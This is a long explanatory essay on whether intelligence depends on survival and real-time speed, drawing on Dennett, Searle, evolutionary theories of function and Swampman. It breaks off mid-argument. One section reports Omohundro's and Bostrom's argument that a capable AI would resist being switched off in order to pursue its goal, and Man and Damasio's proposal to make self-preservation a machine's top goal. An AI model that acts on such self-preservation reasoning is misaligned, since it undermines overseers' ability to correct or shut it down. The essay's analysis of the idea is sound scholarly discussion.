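# Does intelligence depend on survival and real-time pressure?

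## The question and the four claims within it

Philosophers, biologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether intelligence is by nature a means of staying alive, and about the related question of whether a mind too slow for its surroundings can be intelligent. On the survival view, animals have brains to get food and to avoid becoming food. The philosopher Patricia Churchland writes on her website, in a passage based on a 1987 article, that the principal function of nervous systems is to move the organism so that it succeeds at feeding, fleeing, fighting and reproducing. In *Intelligence Primer*, Sloss and Fezer (2025) extend this idea to intelligence itself, and take its core purpose to be self-preservation and reproduction.

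This view raises a puzzle about speed. In *Fast Thinking*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) compared two machines that run the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. Both go through the same reasoning steps and reach the same answer to any question. But if the fast machine needs one second to notice a car and step back, the slow one needs about eleven and a half days, far too late to avoid being hit. One could argue that the slow machine is just as intelligent and merely in an environment too fast for it, or that something that never acts in time is not intelligent, however good its reasoning. Dennett took the second position, at least about what he called practical intelligence.

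### Four claims that can come apart

Arguments about the slow machine tend to run together four claims.

- The origin claim: intelligence evolved because it helped organisms survive and reproduce.
- The survival claim: nothing counts as intelligent unless its abilities serve to keep it alive.
- The timing claim: nothing counts as intelligent unless it can respond before its surroundings make the response useless.
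- The relativity claim: whether, or how far, something is intelligent depends on the speed of the events and agents around it.

The origin claim concerns the past. It gives intelligence an evolutionary function, meaning the effect of a trait for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Animals with hearts left more descendants because of the pumping, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect. (Philosophers have rival theories of biological function, but the origin claim needs only this one.)

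Even if the origin claim is true, the survival claim does not follow. A mathematician paralysed from the neck down might prove theorems in her head while nurses and machines keep her alive. Natural selection shaped the abilities she uses, but her theorems neither feed nor protect her, and hardly anyone would call her less intelligent for that. A defender can answer that the evolutionary function of her abilities is still survival, even though they no longer serve it. But that answer replaces the survival claim with a claim about ancestry, under which a machine without ancestors could not count as intelligent, whatever it could do. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, make the more general objection that even if every existing intelligent agent is an organism, it does not follow that an intelligent agent has to be one.

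The timing claim can hold where the survival claim fails. Dennett mentions control software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence project of the 1980s, and imagines someone who insists that engineers could write the right program, but that it would run a thousand times too slowly to stop a missile. An interceptor has a strict deadline but no life to preserve, and if it works by ramming its target, it destroys itself when it succeeds. Someone could require speed of such a machine before calling it intelligent and still reject the survival claim.

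The timing claim and the relativity claim both rest on real time, the time in which surrounding events unfold, whether or not the thinker has finished thinking. Let *t* be the time a mind needs to produce a response, and *T* the time for which that response stays useful. The timing claim requires *t* ≤ *T*. Equivalently, the speed ratio *T*/*t* must be at least 1, where a speed ratio is how many times faster one agent thinks and acts than another agent or than the events it must handle. If the mind becomes *k* times slower, the ratio drops to *T*/(*kt*). If the world then slows by the same factor, the ratio becomes *kT*/(*kt*), which is *T*/*t* again. Dennett drew this consequence, writing that in a universe where the events that mattered unfolded a hundred times slower, an intelligence could slow down a hundredfold and lose nothing.

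Anyone who accepts the timing claim therefore has reason to accept some form of the relativity claim, because a change in the world can alter the ratio while the mind stays the same. They can avoid this by stipulating a fixed *T*, such as the pace of ordinary human life, but then they have to justify choosing that pace. The relativity claim is much easier to accept when the world slows down than when it speeds up. Critics give the example of a fast hunter, an imagined superintelligence so quick that no human could escape it, whose arrival would hardly seem to make people stupid. One can also hold the relativity claim without the timing claim, by letting speed raise or lower a thing's score without setting a minimum it must reach to count as intelligent.

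The other side of the dispute usually treats intelligence as a disposition, a capacity that a thing can have without showing it. A glass that has never broken is still fragile, because it would break if somebody dropped it. Likewise, a slow mind, one that carries out the same computation as a normal mind but takes far longer, would give the right answer if it had enough time. Dennett partly agrees, writing that his two machines have the same capabilities in one sense, since they compute the same function. But calling intelligence a disposition doesn't settle which disposition it is. The slow machine is disposed to answer correctly given enough time, but not within a second.

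### Two families of definition

People's views on the slow machine depend heavily on how they define intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Many fall into one of two groups.

One family of definitions treats intelligence as success in living. The psychologist Anne Anastasi described it as the combination of abilities "required for survival and advancement within a particular culture", and the engineer Kevin Warwick described it as the mental ability to sustain a successful life. *Computational Concept of the Psyche* (2026) ties general intelligence to an agent's ability to operate in complex environments while satisfying its biological, physical and existential needs.

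The other family of definitions treats intelligence as the ability to solve problems or reach goals, whatever those goals are. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called it the ability to solve hard problems. Legg and Hutter defined it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Ma and Narayanan treat survival as just one such goal, difficult and long-running in a world that keeps changing, and argue that a sufficiently complex goal in a digital environment could require intelligence just as well. Such definitions can still cover much of biology. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) starts from a formula attributed to the psychologist William James, a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it, and applies it to animals, single cells, and groups of cells that organise themselves into a body.

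The choice between the families of definitions nearly settles the dispute. If intelligence is the ability to sustain a life, the survival claim is true by definition, and the timing claim follows almost as directly, since an animal that reacts too late to a predator will not survive for long. If intelligence is the ability to solve hard problems, the slow machine counts as intelligent because it solves every problem that the fast one solves. A thought experiment about slow minds may therefore do little more than reflect the definition people already hold.

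Time pressure can appear in definitions of intelligence based on goals and be absent from those based on survival. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, in a definition from Legg and Hutter's collection, require that the solution be found rapidly, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil counts time among the limited resources that an intelligent system uses well. Neither definition mentions survival. A definition that doesn't mention speed can still involve time, because many goals have deadlines. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025) proposes a "Survival Game" modelled on natural selection. The members of a species line up outside a room, and whoever enters faces a critical question. If *X* is the number of failures before the first success and *N* is the size of the population, the species passes when *X* < *N*, and a smaller *X* means more intelligence. The score depends on the number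 of failures and not on the time taken, so a slow species and a fast one with the same *X* are rated equally intelligent. The same score could also be calculated for a program that isn't alive.

It may not make sense to ask which of these definitions is right. Legg and Hutter think it hard to argue that any definition is objectively correct, though some are more precise and more general than others. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, goes further by drawing on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one. Carnap judged a replacement by its similarity to the old usage, its exactness, its simplicity and its usefulness for framing general laws. He held that one can ask whether it is more satisfactory than a rival but not, strictly, whether it is right or wrong. Chen gives the example of defining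 intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but fails because nobody means that by the word. For the timing claim to pass the same test, the kind of speed it requires must matter to what people already call intelligence.

Chen also recalls Carnap's finding that people arguing about probability in his day were using one word for two ideas, degree of confirmation and long-run frequency, and that no broader concept covered both. The same diagnosis fits much of the dispute over slow minds. Someone who says the slow machine is useless in traffic doesn't contradict someone who says it reasons perfectly, unless one of them adds that only the ability they have in mind counts as intelligence. Both the survival claim and the timing claim include this restriction.

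### The Chinese room, and three words to keep apart

The debate about speed grew out of a thought experiment on another subject. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese, with a story and questions about it written in Chinese. Rules in English tell him which Chinese symbols to pass out in response, based only on the symbols' shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he is following a computer program by hand and does not understand a word of the story. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Many critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and scratch paper, does understand. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not understand. He did not say how long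 this would take. A man working through such a program step by step would need vastly more time for each answer than a Chinese speaker does. Dennett objected to this slowness because he held that speed is essential to intelligence.

His objection concerns intelligence, whereas Searle's conclusion concerns understanding. Both families of definitions treat intelligence as what a thing can do. Understanding is a grasp of meaning. Searle understands stories in English, understands them less well in German, and doesn't understand them at all in Chinese. Consciousness is having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the creature. Searle came to link understanding closely with consciousness, and Dennett thought that consciousness had been Searle's real topic all along. The link is open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that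 someone who rejects it can hold that a program understands without being conscious, or that a robot has the consciousness of a dog and understands no language. Ma and Narayanan also separate consciousness from intelligence. They class consciousness and emotion as human properties, and they would call an uncaring algorithm intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively.

A judgment about speed therefore does not carry over from one of these words to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, meeting extraterrestrials who processed information a thousand times faster than humans would seem to show nothing about the human ability to understand human languages. Someone can agree and still think that the meeting would lower the standing of human intelligence. Similarly, someone can deny that the slow machine is intelligent without denying that it understands or is conscious.

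### What kind of evidence bears on which claim

Comparative biology mainly tests the origin claim. Evidence that animals are better at solving problems when they must search harder for food or outwit more predators would support the claim, and a problem-solving ability that arose as a by-product of something else would count against it. These comparisons can do little to test the survival claim, because every animal in them is alive and has ancestors that survived, so there is no contrasting group. Conceptual argument is more useful here. The survival claim has the form "nothing counts as intelligent unless", so a single clear counterexample would refute it, even an imagined one if it is coherent. Machines are possible real counterexamples. A defender of the survival claim can deny that they are intelligent, but needs a reason other than that they are not alive.

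Evidence that intelligence evolved for survival also does not help answer the question of consciousness. A "zombie," in philosophy, is an imagined being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Predators and mates would have treated zombies and conscious people alike, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so natural selection could not have favored one over the other.

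The evidence on the timing claim is more mixed. A consistent mathematical measure of intelligence that leaves out time would show that speed is not part of the concept itself, though not that the measure captures what people mean by intelligence. Living things that solve problems slowly are possible counterexamples. Engineers can also run the same program on faster and slower hardware, which is about as close as anyone can get to Dennett's pair of machines. Tests on people provide less direct evidence. If quick people also reason better, speed and reasoning are correlated in humans, as height and weight are, but that alone does not make one part of the other.

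The relativity claim needs a different comparison, in which the mind stays the same and only the speed of its surroundings changes. A contest against faster and slower opponents or a thought experiment can provide this, but measurements of the mind alone cannot. With either method, someone still has to decide whether a worse result means less intelligence or only a harder task.

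## Arguments from evolution: does the origin of intelligence fix what it is?

The survival claim is appealing mostly because of evolution. The argument is that if natural selection built brains to keep animals alive, a thing with no life to protect can only imitate intelligence. No single author gives the whole argument, but a strong version has six steps.

1. Intelligence is a complex and costly trait, and natural selection is the only known process that builds such traits.
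2. Natural selection favoured intelligence because it let animals fit their behaviour to changeable surroundings, and so survive and reproduce.
3. The function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it.
4. So the function of intelligence is to help organisms survive and reproduce.
5. The function of intelligence settles what intelligence is, just as the function of pumping blood settles what a heart is.
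6. So nothing counts as intelligent unless its abilities serve to keep it alive.

Steps 1 and 2 state the claim about how intelligence arose. Step 5 is the inference from how intelligence arose to what it is, and most of the argument's problems are in that step.

The best-known version of step 2 is the environmental complexity thesis, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith presents in *Naturalism and teleology* (1996). The thesis is that "the function of cognition is to enable the agent to deal with environmental complexity", where environmental complexity roughly means surroundings that vary and change.

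Selection favours cognition where the world varies too much for a fixed habit and the signs of current conditions are reliable enough to be worth reading. Suppose a snail should feed on safe days and hide on dangerous ones, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If 90 per cent of days are safe, a snail that always feeds is right 90 per cent of the time. A cleverer snail that looks for signs of danger and reads the day correctly 85 per cent of the time does worse, even if looking takes no effort. But if only half the days are safe, the simple snail is right half the time and the cleverer one is still right 85 per cent of the time. In general, let *p* be the share of days on which the more common condition holds, *r* the share of days that the animal reads correctly, and *c* the loss from the effort of reading them, in the same units. Reading the signs is better than a fixed habit only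 if *r* − *c* > *p*.

Mistakes are rarely equally harmful, since failing to notice a predator is worse than missing a meal. In *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, Turner, Morgan and Griffiths contrast the environmental complexity idea with signal detection theory, the mathematics of making decisions from unreliable evidence. Signal detection theory suggests that cognition exploits regularities in the world through built-in biases. On both accounts, cognition evolved because it benefited the animals that had it.

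### Intelligence, or feeling and caring?

Writers who ground the mind in life often defend quite different conclusions, and only some of them are about intelligence.

Bruiger (2021) defends the survival claim in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* His subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He writes that "biologically, intelligence is the ability to survive", and that all living things are therefore intelligent. His reason is that people formed their concept of intelligence from experience with organisms, and that the concept has no consistent basis when separated from biology. On his account, a machine that does not produce and maintain itself is a tool, and any intelligence it shows belongs to its designer or user.

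Grounding intelligence in life doesn't have to exclude machines, though. *Evolutionary Transition*, a book chapter from Antikythera, a think tank on computation, treats the histories of intelligence and life as one. It places AI in that history as the latest in a series of mergers that also produced complex cells and cities.

*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, by the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019), starts from the common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and asks whose goals these are. They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have its own overriding goal of self-preservation. Living things pursue this goal through homeostasis, the regulation of temperature, blood sugar and other bodily states within limits that allow life to continue. Man and Damasio propose building robots on the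 same principle, but they mainly hope to get a machine that cares about what it does and has an equivalent of feeling. An article in Science News, *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, quotes their complaint that "today's robots lack feelings", because engineers haven't designed them to represent their internal state in a way they could experience. A robot without feelings in this sense could still solve hard problems.

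Their one prediction about ability is that such machines would work better across a range of environments. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested a version of this idea on an artificial neural network, a program that learns from examples. They made the network vulnerable to the objects it was classifying, so that its decisions could affect the machinery that made them. They then gradually changed which labels were correct for the data, as if the word for "cat" slowly came to mean "dog". The vulnerable network adapted better, especially when the labels changed fastest. It also did better when the rate of change varied.

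This result fits Godfrey-Smith's emphasis on changeable surroundings, and it is some evidence that having something at stake helps a learner. But the advantage appeared only under certain conditions, and the networks with nothing at stake also learned, so the result doesn't show that intelligence requires having something at stake.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, separates caring from knowing more sharply. He argues that only living agents have desires, motivation and values, because the physical processes that keep them alive are inseparable from their thinking. But he considers cognitive states such as knowing, remembering and perceiving relatively easy to produce in digital systems. He also doubts that the essence of agency is a drive to preserve oneself above all else. Someone could accept all of this and still deny that intelligence depends on survival, by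 holding that a digital system can be intelligent without wanting anything.

### What hearts and brains are for

Step 3 of the argument ties a trait's function to past selection. It comes from the selected-effects theory, which the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in the 1980s and early 1990s. One attraction of the theory is that it explains how a trait can have a function it fails to perform. Most sperm cells never reach an egg, and a heart in cardiac arrest pumps no blood, but sperm are still for fertilising eggs and hearts are still for pumping blood. Present effects can't explain a trait's function in these cases, because the trait isn't producing the relevant effect.

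Swampman is a standard test case for the selected-effects theory. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning kills him in a swamp and, by chance, turns a nearby dead tree into his exact physical duplicate. Swampman walks home and appears to greet Davidson's friends. But he has no ancestors and no past, so according to the theory, neither his heart nor his brain has a function, even though his heart pumps.

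Davidson thought that Swampman could not recognise Davidson's friends, because he had never met them, and could not mean anything by his words, because he had never learned them. Millikan, who explains beliefs in terms of functions, accepts that Swampman has no beliefs. She replies to critics that her theory describes what functions are in the actual world, much as a chemist's theory describes what water is, so intuitions about freak duplicates don't count against it.

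That reply may protect the theory of function, but it does little for step 5. Given a chess problem or a broken engine, Swampman would, by the terms of the story, do exactly what Davidson would have done. Anyone who denies that he is intelligent has to base the denial on his lack of a past, since that is all he is missing.

An artificial heart raises the same issue. It has no evolutionary history, and it keeps the patient alive rather than itself. It can still have a function if functions can also come from a designer. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby (2002) take this view of thermostats, tracing their function to the engineer's intentions and the functions of organisms to natural selection. But a surgeon can find out whether an artificial heart pumps by measuring blood flow, without knowing where its function came from.

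The analogy in step 5 doesn't account for the difference between being a heart and being able to pump. "Heart" may well name a kind of organ with a certain function, which is why a heart that has stopped is still a heart. Being able to pump is a capacity, and a heart damaged beyond repair has lost it. The word "intelligent" seems to describe a capacity too. A brain too badly injured to solve any problem is still an organ for thinking, but nobody would call its owner intelligent for that reason. So the theory of function could be right about what brains are for and still leave open what intelligence is.

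The survival claim is also ambiguous. A thing's abilities might "serve to keep it alive" in the sense that they do so now, or that they did so for its ancestors. Swampman meets only the present-day condition, since he has no ancestors but would jump out of the way of a car, and the paralysed mathematician meets only the historical one. A defender of the claim could accept either condition as enough. But suppose the lightning had copied the mathematician instead. Her duplicate would have no ancestors and would depend on nurses to stay alive, yet she would go on proving theorems. The defender would have to say that she is not intelligent.

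Ordinary people also pose a problem for the present-day condition. The chapter from Antikythera contrasts the Pirahã, an Amazonian people who can walk into the jungle with no tools and return three days later with food, with city dwellers who could not survive on their own. Most New Yorkers would do badly in that jungle. Their intelligence could be said to keep them alive in New York by getting them jobs and groceries, but then "keeping alive" would cover nearly everything a person does.

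### Uses that natural selection did not favour

The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" in 1982 for a useful trait that natural selection did not build for its present use. Feathers are a familiar example, since they probably kept animals warm before any used them to fly. Reading is a clearer example for the mind. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and until recently most people could not read, so natural selection can hardly have built the brain for reading. If reading a difficult book takes intelligence, then intelligence has some uses it did not evolve for.

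One reply is that every exaptation starts from an adaptation, so the original function still explains why the ability exists. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of a male robin, which will attack a tuft of red feathers because the tuft triggers machinery that evolved to drive off rival robins. The attack achieves nothing, but they still call the machinery intelligent and treat its pursuit of useless goals as a by-product. This reply supports the origin claim well, but it does not support the survival claim for abilities such as reading or algebra. It explains where those abilities came from, but they are just as intelligent when they serve no biological need.

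Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, argued in 1869 that natural selection alone could not explain human intelligence. He had lived among indigenous peoples in the Amazon and the Malay Archipelago, and he thought their brains were nearly as capable as a European philosopher's but that their way of life required little more than the mind of an ape. Natural selection cannot produce an ability before it has any use, so Wallace concluded that some higher intelligence had guided human evolution.

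The psychologist Steven Pinker answers that Wallace greatly underestimated what it takes to live by hunting and gathering. He argues that humans evolved to occupy the "cognitive niche", a term from Tooby and the anthropologist Irven DeVore for a way of life that depends on working out how things behave and sharing what one learns. Cosmides and Tooby describe hunters of the !Kung San, a people of southern Africa, who poison their arrows with the larvae of a single local species of beetle, which is toxic only at that stage. No instinct for using these beetles could have evolved. Prey animals need many generations to evolve a defence, whereas a hunter can devise a new weapon within a lifetime, so improvising gives people a large advantage. Pinker suggests that people can do mathematics and philosophy because they extend ideas about objects, places and forces to abstract subjects by metaphor,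 and combine these ideas in endless new ways.

If this is right, Wallace's problem no longer counts against the origin claim. But higher mathematics is then a new use of older abilities, which is the claim made in the exaptation objection. Cosmides and Tooby report that Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to attain goals despite obstacles by making decisions that follow truth-obeying rules. Survival isn't part of this definition, and they note that a robot or a space alien could meet it.

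### Surviving without much intelligence

Bacteria have survived for more than three billion years without brains. If intelligence were simply the ability to survive, they would be among the most intelligent things on Earth. Pinker mocks this idea by asking whether a toadstool is brilliant because it is so good at staying where it is. Bruiger comes close to accepting the idea, since he holds that living things are successful by definition and that every species is smart enough for its niche. But the word "intelligence" would then no longer distinguish a person from a mould.

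Bacteria show that survival alone explains rather little about intelligence, since most organisms survive without a mind like ours. They don't strictly refute the survival claim, which doesn't say that everything that stays alive is intelligent. The snail arithmetic suggests that a brain is a net disadvantage wherever one simple response is right nearly all the time, which would explain why so many organisms do without one.

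Lyon, in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, uses bacteria to support Godfrey-Smith's thesis. Microbiologists accept that bacteria with more signalling proteins, which help a cell detect and respond to conditions around it, tend to live in more complex surroundings. Lyon cautions that the number of these proteins is not always a reliable guide to how complex a bacterium's behaviour is. Still, if the pattern holds, environmental complexity and cognition are linked even in organisms without brains, and "without much intelligence" is a matter of degree.

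Another objection is that natural selection acts on what animals do, regardless of what goes on inside them. Ticks drop from trees when they smell butyric acid, which mammals give off, so they usually land on something with blood to drink. Cosmides and Tooby point out that this takes only a direct link from smell to muscle, and the tick needs no idea of its goal. Natural selection will preserve a reflex if it produces the right behaviour. A history of selection for survival therefore can't explain what distinguishes reasoning from reflex, because both have that history. Godfrey-Smith's thesis is also neutral on this point, since it doesn't depend on any particular theory of how the mental machinery works, according to a review of his book in Times Higher Education.

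The reply is that no animal could inherit a separate reflex for every situation. If the right response depends on ten yes-or-no features of a situation, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and with thirty features there are more than a billion. Selection for the right behaviour in varied surroundings would therefore favour machinery that works out what to do. This seems correct, but it doesn't easily support the survival claim. It locates intelligence in how the machinery handles situations that nobody prepared it for, and that description doesn't require the machinery to belong to something alive.

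### Dedicated and improvisational intelligence

People sometimes summarize the survival view as the claim that intelligence exists only to keep an organism alive. How far "only" is true depends on the kind of intelligence, and Cosmides and Tooby distinguish two. A system has dedicated intelligence if it is well designed to solve a particular set of adaptive problems, which are problems that an animal's ancestors faced repeatedly and whose solution helped them or their relatives reproduce. Improvisational intelligence adds components that exploit new or temporary conditions to reach an adaptive result.

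Human color vision is an example of dedicated intelligence. At sunset a banana reflects far more red light than yellow, but it still looks yellow because the visual system corrects for the changes in daylight that our ancestors lived with. Under sodium lamps, which our ancestors never saw, the correction fails, and red, green and blue cars all look muddy brown. The !Kung hunter's poisoned arrow is an example of improvisational intelligence because it depends on facts about one beetle in one place.

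Dedicated intelligence is almost entirely limited to the task it evolved for. The tick's circuit, for example, gets it onto mammals and does little else. Improvisational intelligence is different, because someone who improvises has to be able to pursue almost anything as a step towards something else. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of Zorro, the masked hero, who plays the fool so that nobody will guess who he is. Looking foolish isn't useful in itself, but a mind that can choose it as a step can choose countless other steps, and can also pursue them for their own sake. They conclude that evolution towards improvisational intelligence produces, as a by-product, a system that can work out how to reach a large range of seemingly arbitrary goals.

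Cosmides and Tooby also say that the evolution of improvisational intelligence faces the problem of keeping its use tied to adaptive goals. If something else has to keep the ability directed at survival and reproduction, then the same ability can be used for other goals. The claim that intelligence exists only to keep an organism alive may be true of why it evolved, but by their own account it is false of what improvisational intelligence can do.

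Their definitions mention adaptive problems, but they wrote them for organisms, so the definitions don't commit them to the survival claim. One difficult case they discuss is an autistic man who spends all his time memorising the telephone book. They think he shows some features of intelligence and lacks others, because his goal is unrelated to any problem his ancestors faced. If he turned out to be an alien whose home planet's coordinates were hidden in the book, the same behaviour would seem more intelligent. One could also say that only our opinion of his goal has changed. For machines, they suggest that one could use a similar definition after specifying what the machine is for. A machine built to prove theorems would then be intelligent if its design was good for proving theorems.

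It is unclear how improvisational intelligence could evolve at all, because natural selection needs conditions that recur over many generations, and a new problem by definition has not occurred before. General reasoning also takes a lot of computation, because the possibilities to consider multiply quickly. Cosmides and Tooby think this explains why only one lineage in four billion years has evolved such intelligence. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, instead finds general intelligence in many species. He argues that new problems are only superficially new. They share abstract relations, such as similarity, cause and effect, and the tendency of some things to vary together, which have been present in every generation. On his theory, general intelligence is an adaptation to those relations rather than to novelty itself. But the same relations hold among stars and chemicals, so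 a mind adapted to them could be useful on subjects that never affected anyone's survival.

### Survival as a means to other goals

Intelligence could also lead to self-preservation, whereas the argument so far has assumed that any link between them exists because survival came first. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 paper, which Man and Damasio cite, that a sufficiently capable AI system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself, even if nobody had designed it to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the same idea. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on.

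An agent has some reason to continue existing whenever doing so makes its goal more likely to come about, although other considerations may outweigh that reason. This is true of most ambitious goals, because the agent itself is usually the one most reliably working towards its goal. There are exceptions, such as an interceptor that destroys itself by ramming its target. An agent that has finished its task, or knows that a better successor will take over, may also have no reason to continue. To act on such a reason, an agent also has to understand that it could be switched off, which a simple program doesn't.

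In evolution, similarly, staying alive is a means to leaving descendants. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of the stickleback, a small fish. The male risks his life to defend the eggs in his nest, and he takes more risk when there are more eggs. If he were adapted only to survive, he would swim away. People also give up their lives for children, countries and causes, sometimes after careful thought, and we don't usually conclude that they were less intelligent than people who saved themselves.

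Man and Damasio would build self-preservation into a machine as its highest goal. If Omohundro is right, a capable machine might acquire it as a subgoal even if no one built it in. Then the tendency of intelligent things to protect themselves would be poor evidence for the survival claim, because intelligence combined with almost any lasting goal would produce it.

### The missing premise

There is a good case that intelligence evolved because it helped organisms, and the qualifications it needs don't undermine it. Natural selection probably favoured cognition where surroundings changed, but in patterns organisms could detect. It favoured reproduction, not just survival, and many of the most impressive human abilities are probably by-products or new uses of older ones.

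Getting from there to the survival claim requires a further premise, that the function of intelligence settles what intelligence is. The example of the heart counts against using the premise this way. Hearts, livers and lungs all evolved because they helped animals survive, so survival can't be what makes something a heart. If any function makes something a heart, it is pumping blood. By the same reasoning, the defining function of intelligence would be its own particular job, which is dealing with complexity on Godfrey-Smith's thesis and grasping abstract relations on Koenigshofer's. Survival would explain why natural selection preserved an ability to do that job, but it wouldn't be part of the job.

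Man and Damasio's question about whose goals a machine pursues suggests a more promising premise. One could argue that intelligence requires goals of one's own, and that only a thing with something to lose can have them. Bruiger argues similarly that nothing matters to a machine unless it depends on its surroundings for its continued existence. But he also allows that a conscious person's tasks are not necessarily those of the biological organism, which makes it harder to insist that every real goal derives from the goal of staying alive. His view that a tool's intelligence belongs to its maker also has an odd consequence. If a programmer writes a chess program that easily beats her, his view credits her with a skill she doesn't have.

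This premise does not depend on evolution, whether or not it can be defended. Swampman would satisfy it immediately, because he would need food and could drown. A robot that had to keep itself running might also satisfy it, despite having no ancestors.

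## Thought experiments about minds that are too slow

A robot that has to keep itself running must find its charger before its battery dies, or having something at stake does it no good. Dennett's *Fast Thinking* is the main source for the view that this kind of lateness counts against a thing's intelligence. He wrote it in reply to Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, and he comes to the question of speed by asking what a brain could be made of.

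### From flat brains to fast molecules

The argument starts with *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A critic objected that such beings could not exist, because intelligence needs a richly connected brain, and five things on a flat surface can't all be wired to each other without wires crossing. Dennett calls this objection plausible but false. John von Neumann proved that a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation a computer can, is possible in two dimensions. Signals can take turns where two wires would cross, as cars do at traffic lights. Waiting takes time, so a flat brain could compute whatever a three-dimensional one can, but more slowly.

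He then writes that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature that can't work out what is changing around it fast enough to fend for itself is "not practically intelligent", however complex it is. He therefore thinks it is no accident that brains are three-dimensional, and he thinks nothing flat could control the quick, intelligent behaviour of a normal person.

Dennett then applies the same reasoning to computers. Almost all computers of the 1980s were serial, so they did one thing at a time. A serial machine can in principle compute anything that a parallel one can, but it takes far too long to recognise patterns or search memory. *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990) describes how this puzzled engineers. Signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain, yet computer simulations of vision took much longer than a real visual system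 does. The Churchlands' explanation is that the brain works on millions of signals at once. In a layered network of simple units, each layer needs the same time whether it has four units or a hundred million. Dennett infers that only a massively parallel machine could control quick human behaviour, though he considers this scientifically likely rather than proven.

Such a machine might still be electronic. Dennett reports an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, some 100,000 times more than the parallel computers of the day. Computing speed per dollar had grown tenfold about every seven years, so an affordable machine as fast as the brain seemed a few decades away. (The fastest supercomputers reached 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in 2008.) But the estimate could be much too low if each neuron is itself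 a tiny computer that uses the molecules inside it to work out when to fire. An electronic model of the neuron would have to keep pace with those molecules using larger, and so perhaps slower, parts. Engineers might then understand the neuron perfectly and still be unable to imitate it in real time.

Dennett calls this step highly speculative. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás had told him that a neuron could not exploit the speed of its molecules. A nerve impulse is enormous compared with a change in one molecule, so the molecule's result would have to spread and grow before it could affect the impulse, and that would use up all the time saved. Other neuroscientists were less sure, but they had no better mechanism to suggest. Dennett judges the molecular argument "inconclusive at best, and very likely forlorn", but he keeps it to illustrate the possibility that brains might be as hard to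 simulate in time as the weather. Meteorologists understood the equations of the weather, yet the largest computers of the time could not simulate it accurately soon enough for a useful forecast.

### Proposition (D) and Searle's conclusion

All this supports a claim Dennett labels (D), that nobody could program an electronic digital computer to produce what a human brain produces, namely "control of the swift, intelligent, intentional activity exhibited by normal human beings". He contrasts it with (S), his version of Searle's conclusion, that no program could ever be enough to produce the mental states with meaning that brains produce.

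The two propositions sound alike, but different discoveries would count against them. A robot with a silicon brain that walked, talked and dodged traffic as well as anyone would refute (D). Searle would say that it might still have no mind, and he had already conceded that, for all he knew, silicon chips could imitate a brain's behaviour in real time. If every computer anyone ever built turned out to be too slow, (D) would be true, but that would not settle whether programs can produce meaning. Dennett thinks (S) is incoherent and (D) is a respectable empirical claim. He is not convinced of (D), but thinks it would be foolish to bet against it. So although he defends the idea of machine minds, he is more doubtful than Searle about whether anyone could build one.

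Searle and Dennett disagree about which powers of the brain matter. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, says that an artificial mind would need powers at least equal to the brain's, just as an electric engine must match a petrol engine's output to drive a car as fast. He means the power to cause mental states, whereas Dennett means the power to guide a body through life. This is why Searle can dismiss parallel computers so quickly. A serial machine can compute any function that a parallel one can, so in his view parallel processing offers no escape from the Chinese room. He is right that the two can compute the same functions, but Dennett cared about parallel machines only for the time they save.

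Dennett then makes a concession that weakens the link between speed and intelligence. He says that if (D) were true, engineers would never build a computer-controlled humanoid that could live among people, but AI researchers who wanted a theory of the mind would lose little. Slow hardware would limit their experiments, but they could still claim to have uncovered "the essence of mentality". If a slow program can contain the essence of mentality, it is hard to see how speed could be part of that essence. One way to reconcile the two passages starts from the quotation marks he puts around "of the essence". In a contract, "time is of the essence" makes a deadline binding, so the buyer may refuse late goods, but it does not define the goods. On this reading, Dennett means that intelligent action has deadlines.

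### Two machines running one program

Dennett later described two machines, one about a million times slower than the other. The slow one is made of beer cans tied together with string. The argument has four steps.

1. Both machines run the same program, so they compute the same function.
2. Only the fast one has the power to guide a moving body through the real world.
3. The power to guide a body in this way is what matters for having a mind.
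4. So we may call the fast machine "literally a mind" and withhold that title from the slow one.

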